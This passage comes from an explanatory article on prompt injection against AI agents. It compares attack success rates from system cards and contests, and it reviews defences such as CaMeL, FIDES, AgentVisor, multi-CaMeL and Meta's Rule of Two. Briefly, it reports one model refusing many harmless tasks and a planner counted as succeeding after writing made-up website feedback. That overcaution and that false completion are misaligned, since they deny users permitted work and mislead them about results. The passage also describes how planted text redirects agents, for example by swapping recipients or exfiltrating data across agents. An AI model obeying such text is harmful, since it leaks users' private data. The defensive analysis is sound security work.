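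Some attack strategies worked across several model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, so an attacker can develop an approach on one company's model and use it on another's. But not every attack transfers. The organisers released 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed commercial ones.

The rates depend on the contestants as well as the models. A model attacked by beginners will look safer than one attacked by experts, and failed experiments count as attempts. The models are also older now, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both date from 2025. The organisers plan to run new contests every quarter, which should help keep the results current.

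### What developers report about their own models

The September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, a report on the model's safety tests, gives three results relevant to injection, each with the figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The results come from different tests, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Setting | Attempts | Did the attacker adapt to Astra? | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
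|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker | Planted text in third-party content | Average per attempt | OpenAI doesn't say | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan, an outside testing company | Coding, tool use and operating a computer | At least one success in 15 | No, the attacks came from earlier contests | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Simulated message board | Browsing task, with improper instructions from other agents | Share of runs | No, the messages were already on the board | 52% | 0% |

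Astra improved on Sol in all three, but by different amounts. Its failure rate was about one-eighteenth of Sol's against GPT-Red but only about a third of Sol's on Gray Swan's attacks, possibly because OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra. OpenAI took half of its jailbreak test prompts from an attacker not used in training, but the card describes no such precaution for injection. Gray Swan's result is therefore the better guide to unfamiliar attacks, although its 1,810 texts date from the first months of 2026 and nobody had tuned them to Astra.

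The message board test is one of the few that use text from other agents. OpenAI stored the board in the agent's browser cache and filled it with messages that encouraged the agent to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and Astra in 27%, but Astra never followed the instructions. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% for Sol is not an estimate of its behaviour in ordinary use.

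An average can also hide a weakness in a particular setting. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-Red's attacks on the GPT-5.6 family succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Luna had the best result, yet it was the only one of five models to follow planted instructions in the GitHub replay. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer, succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time. Models seem to be better at ranking a user below a developer than at judging which instructions in a tool result to follow.

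In one test from a system card that Anthropic released in February 2026, prompt injection succeeded more often with repeated attempts. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. VentureBeat notes that the card reports results separately for four kinds of agent, so these figures don't represent the model as a whole.

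The figures above are for earlier models, and both companies have since released newer ones. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

### Why a low success rate is not enough

An attacker who can send one email can usually send a hundred. By the formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> for *k* independent attempts with success rate *p*, an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. At 0.21%, Astra's rate against GPT-Red, the chance would be 19% after 100 tries and 88% after 1,000.

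Measured results grow more slowly than the formula predicts. The table compares the formula with Anthropic's tests, including the Claude Opus 4.5 figures given at the start.

| Test | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| February 2026 card, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

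With independent attempts, the February test would have reached 78.6% after about eight tries instead of 200.

The main reason is probably the one suggested earlier for Opus 4.5, that some targets are much weaker than others. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time in one tenth of all tasks and never in the rest, so its average success rate is 1%. After 100 tries it will almost certainly have worked in the weak tasks but in none of the others. The overall rate is then about 10%, rather than the 63% it would be if every task had a 1% chance per try. This is only partly reassuring for a company, because if its own agent does one of the weak tasks, the attacker will almost certainly succeed.

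The same reasoning applies to Astra's 8.5% over 15 attempts. That figure implies a success rate of about 0.6% per attempt if every scenario is equally hard. If some scenarios are weaker than others, the average rate per attempt must be higher, because many of the successes are repeats in the same weak scenarios.

Attackers can also do better than the formula predicts, because it holds *p* constant. A person who learns from each failure raises *p* with every try, and a strategy that transfers between models may start with a high *p*. A company that notices a run of failed attempts can lower *p* by blocking the sender or repairing the weakness.

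When *k* times *p* is small, the formula gives roughly that product. Halving the number of tries an outsider gets then reduces the risk about as much as halving the model's failure rate, without requiring a better model. A mail assistant could stop reading messages from an unknown address after the filter has flagged several of them. This limit is easy to set but hard to enforce, because an attacker can open new addresses for free.

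## Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

Some designs assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, so they keep a fooled model from starting an action the attacker chose. Limiting an attacker's attempts doesn't prevent this, because the model's output still determines what happens after it reads a stranger's email. In these designs, untrusted text may supply values, such as a date or an address, but it never determines which tool runs. Parameterized queries protect databases in the same way, by fixing the command before the user's input arrives.

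### Two models, one of them without tools

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to the quarantined model, which has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, stores the untrusted text in variables and gives the privileged model only the variables' names.

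Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model asks the controller for the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, the controller stores it as VAR2, and the privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user. Only the quarantined model reads the email, and it can't act on any instructions the email contains.

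Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model picks from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model. He called his own solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build, makes the assistant worse to use, and fails if one programming mistake lets untrusted text through to the privileged model.

The design also has a gap that Willison missed. A user might ask the assistant to send Bob a document, using the address in some meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, but text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then uses the correct tool and document but sends the document to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed this out in 2025, when they presented CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that tries to close the gap.

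### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a record of where every value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request, but no tool results, and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted version of the Python language.
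2. An interpreter, which is a program that runs the plan line by line, calls the tools and stores what they return. The privileged model doesn't see these results.
3. Where the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which has to return the fact in a set form, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their tags.
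5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the tool, the values and their tags, and decides whether the call may go ahead. The system can refer doubtful calls to the user.

This is a form of information-flow control, which labels data by source and blocks actions that depend on data with the wrong label. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of labels, both of which predate language models by decades. Confidentiality labels keep sensitive data from people who aren't allowed to see it, and integrity labels keep untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need reliable input.

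The rule for combining labels is strict. If a value *z* comes from *x* and *y*, then

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

and *z* counts as trusted only if *x* and *y* both do. A summary of nine internal memos and one stranger's email is therefore untrusted, and only people who may read all ten may read it.

### "Send the report to the address in this document"

Suppose the user gives the mail assistant this request. The document came from a supplier, and the report is in the company's own files. The plan has four steps: open the document, extract an address, fetch the report and send it. The labels might look like this:

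| Value | Source | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | The supplier | No | The user and the supplier |
| Address | The quarantined model, from the document | No | The user and the supplier |
| Report | Company files | Yes | Employees and two outside auditors |

In this invented example, the company's policy lets the assistant send a file to anyone on the file's list of readers. It bans sending files to free webmail addresses and leaves the decision on any other recipient to the user.

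| What the document contains | Result |
|---|---|
| The address of the auditor the user had in mind | Allowed, because the auditor may read the report |
| An address at a company that isn't on the list | The user decides, and can see that the address came from the supplier's document |
| A free webmail address | Blocked |
| A planted request to forward the inbox as well | No effect, because the plan has no such step |
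| The other auditor's address, put there by an attacker | Allowed, although the user meant someone else |

The planted request fails however persuasive it is, because the model that wrote the plan never read it. Cases that go to the user still have all the weaknesses of human approval, but the approval screen can now show where the address came from. The attack that uses the other auditor's address succeeds because every label is correct and the policy permits the result.

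### CaMeL's guarantee and its results

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can't add a tool call that the plan didn't contain, though it can still affect which of the plan's branches the interpreter takes. CaMeL also guarantees that every call obeys the policy, but this doesn't stop harmful calls that the policy allows.

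*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) quotes CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo for two models from 2025. None of 963 attacks succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one did with OpenAI's o4-mini. The share of tasks completed varied far more. With o4-mini, CaMeL completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of tasks across the four settings. With Gemini, it completed about half in three settings and 1.4% in the travel setting. These are probably shares of attacked runs, since 1.4% of AgentDojo's 20 travel tasks would be less than one task. The planner has to write a working program for data it has never seen. A weaker planner mostly makes the assistant less useful rather than less secure, because the interpreter provides the security.

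*SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo and found a much larger drop in task completion. Again no attack succeeded, this time in 629 attempts. But when no attack was present, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. The team had to adapt CaMeL's code for the comparison and was promoting a competing system, so a careful installation might complete more than 29.

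### FIDES: letting the agent look, at a price

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES, in which the agent works one step at a time and doesn't need a full plan in advance. The agent's context window has its own trust label. When a tool returns data less trusted than the context, FIDES puts the data in a variable and shows the agent only the variable's name. The agent may open the variable, but then its whole context becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions such as payments.

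The agent can also have a quarantined model answer a narrow question about the hidden text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES records in the label how much information the answer can hold. A choice among *n* options carries at most

log₂ *n* bits

so a yes-or-no answer carries one bit and a choice among eight options carries three. A policy can accept an answer that small, because an attacker can't fit a new instruction into one bit.

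The formal guarantee is "explicit secrecy", which means that secret data can't flow directly into anything the attacker can observe. The attacker may still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. For prompt injection, the more important protection is the policy, which allows a consequential call only if the decision to make it came from a trusted context. Both protections assume that the labels are correct and the tools behave as described.

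Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and one static attack. An ordinary agent carried out 152 of the attackers' tasks, and FIDES with its policy carried out none. The table shows how many of the users' tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
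| Ordinary agent with labels and policy | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding text in variables recovers some of the utility lost to a strict policy, but averaged over the four settings, FIDES's completion rate was still about 34 points lower than the unprotected agent's. The paper reports a gap of only 6.3 points with o1, a stronger model, in runs with the policy switched off. Without the policy, FIDES let 21 attacks through on GPT-4o.

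The zero also depends on how the team set up the test. They labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that AgentDojo's attacks use, but a developer doesn't know in advance where attacks will come from. Their policies checked whether the decision to call a tool was trusted but did not require the values passed to it to be trusted, so an attacker who swapped an address would only have to get past the confidentiality rule.

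### Newer versions

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues argue that comparisons like the one above are unfair to systems such as FIDES, because in practice an unprotected agent would ask a person before each risky action, while an agent with labels needs to ask only when the policy can't clear the action. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and tells the model which labels and policies apply, so it can plan around them. On AgentDojo, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES and completed up to 9% more tasks with no approvals.

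PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text. If an email contains a to-do list with ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. The team counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that the user would always agree. During an attack, endorsing an email could be riskier than approving single actions, because the user vouches for all of its text, including any that is invisible on the screen.

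CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, checks the plan before any tool runs. For example, a security team might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, possibly after a long investigation. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a map of every path execution could take, searches for one that breaks the rule, and returns it to the planner for repair. It simplifies loops to keep the map finite, so it may reject some safe plans.

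### AgentVisor: a model that checks another model

Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, use a language model as the guard but restrict what it reads. The agent works normally and may read planted text. Before each tool call, a second model, the visor, makes three checks:

- **Suitability.** Does this tool fit the role that the developer gave the assistant?
- **Taint.** Does the purpose of the call follow from the user's request and the earlier steps?
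- **Integrity.** Do the values, such as the recipient, match what the user specified?

The visor receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the proposed call and a short history of earlier calls, but not the emails or web pages themselves. If a check fails, the visor returns the reason, and the agent gets one chance to revise the call. The revised call runs without a second check.

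On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the visor, AgentVisor cut the success rate of the most effective attack from 45.1% to 0.7%. Utility under that attack rose from 57.7% to 63.8%, and utility without an attack stayed at 85%. The other six attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time even without a defence, so most of the evidence for AgentVisor comes from one attack. The visor made tasks take about 40% longer when there was no attack. The chance to revise is essential, because utility under attack fell to 13.3% when the visor could only block calls.

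AgentVisor's "taint" check relies on a model to judge whether a call seems to serve the user, rather than tracking labels, so it offers no guarantee like CaMeL's. An attacker can still reach the visor indirectly, through the values in the proposed call and the short summaries of earlier results. Ying and colleagues tried one adaptive attack, with text addressed to the visor, and it never succeeded. However, they tested only handwritten attacks, and their paper doesn't describe repeatedly refining them, the method that broke most of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

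In the report example, AgentVisor would have the same difficulty as a careful person, because the user asked for the address in the document and any address there appears to match the request.

### Where the guarantees stop

In some tasks, the agent's next step depends on what it reads. If a user asks an agent to do whatever is on a to-do list, for example, nobody can plan the work without reading the list. Costa and colleagues count 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks as this kind, along with 10% of its travel tasks, 42.9% of its Slack tasks and 43.8% of its banking tasks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an agent that legitimately needs to follow outside documentation, which conservative label rules would forbid.

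*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) offers a compromise in which a subagent that has read untrusted text can keep calling tools within the limits its labels set. CaMeL instead adds more branches to the plan, but each branch that depends on untrusted data gives an attacker some influence. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer. The computer-use plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. About 40% of the branch conditions in the computer-use plans depended on what the agent observed.

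CaMeL's protection depends on correct policies and correct trust labels. Its developers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain the policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, wrote that he has trouble thinking such policies through. Peters-Gill and colleagues report a criticism that CaMeL's interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted when it depends on an untrusted condition, especially through a branch that the plan didn't take. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python features such as error handling make it hard to prove where information flows.

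A permitted action can still contain harmful values. The wrong auditor received the report because the policy allowed both auditors. Narrower policies would catch more of these cases but also send more legitimate requests to the user.

An injection can corrupt content without changing any action. Costa and colleagues note that an email could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary. The plan would still run as written, but the user would receive nothing useful. AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks on FIDES with its policy, but Costa's team reclassified all three as not real successes. One category they excluded was attacks that alter text without altering the agent's plan. That is reasonable for a system meant to control actions, but the count of zero successful attacks leaves these out.

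Tricking a reviewing agent into giving a false verdict is another attack of this kind. Limiting the quarantined model's answer to "accept" or "reject" doesn't prevent it, because the attacker only wants to change that answer.

### Labels that travel between agents

Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL on GPT-5.2: an orchestrator, an agent that read a database and an agent that sent notifications. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. Text planted in the database caused it to also email the applicants' details to an outsider.

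The database agent and the orchestrator both followed their original plans, but the orchestrator put the summary, including the planted text, into its instructions to the notification agent. The notification agent treated those instructions as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted text and wrote a plan that included the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if one tool returns untrusted data and an agent can put tool results into its instructions to another.

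Multi-CaMeL, the proposed remedy, splits each message between agents into instructions and data. The interpreter rejects the instructions if they depend on any tool result. The data keeps its source labels in transit, and the receiving agent's privileged model can't read it. In the contract theft described earlier, the retrieval agent's summary would arrive as data, so the false claim about a required copy couldn't become a task.

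The team measured the effect on a version of AgentDojo that divides each job among several agents, with 97 tasks and 949 attacks per model:

| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | Utility, no CaMeL | Utility, CaMeL on each agent | Utility, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
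| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two differ by only about nine attacks in 4,745, so the proof and the demonstration support multi-CaMeL better than the benchmark does.

The paper calls the loss of utility modest for the strongest models, which is generous. GPT-5.5 lost about 21 points on a benchmark where no attack had worked against it even without the defence. The benchmark's attacks are static, so that result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 needs no defence. GPT-4.1, which badly needed protection, lost 54 points. Fable 5 did better than the table suggests, because it refused many harmless tasks. On the 45 it didn't refuse, its utility fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

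Some tasks were also counted as completed when they weren't really done. In one run that the paper presents as a success, the user wanted to send two people feedback on their websites. The planner couldn't read the sites, so it wrote compliments about their design and content in advance.

These tests were run with no policies configured, so they measured the effect of separating instructions from data, not what labels add when a policy acts on them. The tested systems were also strict hierarchies, in which every agent has one parent, so the results don't cover agents that message one another freely or share memory.

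Other projects extend labels in ways that multi-CaMeL doesn't. *Flowsh* (2026) stores labels with the files an agent writes, so a note based on a stranger's email is still marked untrusted in a later session. *SafeFlow* (2026) traces suspicious content through messages between agents, but language models do part of the tracing, so the same events can produce different evidence on different runs.

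Strict labels also tend to spread until they cover most of what a system does, a problem called label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated this without language models in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). In their simulation, some tools produced sensitive data, and any agent that received or merely forwarded that data permanently kept its restrictive label. They measured the share of tool calls that ended up with this label, since a policy might block those calls.

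Labels spread least when agents could contact each other directly. With 5 agents and 4 sensitive calls out of 20, labels affected about 5 percentage points more of the calls when everything went through an orchestrator. But direct contact gets harder to monitor as agents are added, because *n* agents have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, which is 10 for 5 agents and 190 for 20. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also reduced the spread. No arrangement stopped it, so a working system needs some safe way to remove labels, which Gregory and colleagues leave for future work. Their labels marked secrecy, but labels for untrusted text would spread in the same way under the same rules.

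### Simpler rules for restricting an agent

Many developers will not build an interpreter that tracks labels. In 2025 Beurer-Kellner and colleagues published a set of design patterns for them. As Conffab's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* quotes the paper, general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models. Developers should therefore deliberately restrict what each agent can do. Two of the six patterns are the dual-model design and CaMeL's method of writing the plan as code. The other four are simpler:

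| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list, such as "show order status", and never reads the result |
| Plan, then execute | The assistant commits to "search, draft, save" before it opens any mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each message and answers only whether it is an invoice, and ordinary code counts the answers |
| Context minimisation | The software turns a customer's question into a database search, then deletes the question before the model writes its reply |

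Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler still. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as human approval.

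A mail assistant could satisfy the rule by reading messages only from trusted senders, by working without private data, or by sending mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, which Meta credits, but it also covers actions that change things, such as deleting files and altering records.

A developer can apply the Rule of Two in an afternoon without special software, but the rule is coarse. It permits an agent with no private data to read strangers' bug reports and close them, so a planted instruction could still make the agent close a valid security report. Meta says the rule targets only the most serious consequences and doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's answers. Because the rule applies to a single session, it also gives little protection if the agent saves a poisoned note and loads it in a later session.

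In a system with several agents, the developer has to apply the rule to the whole group. The agents in the contract theft together had all three properties, though the retrieval agent and the acting agent each had only two.
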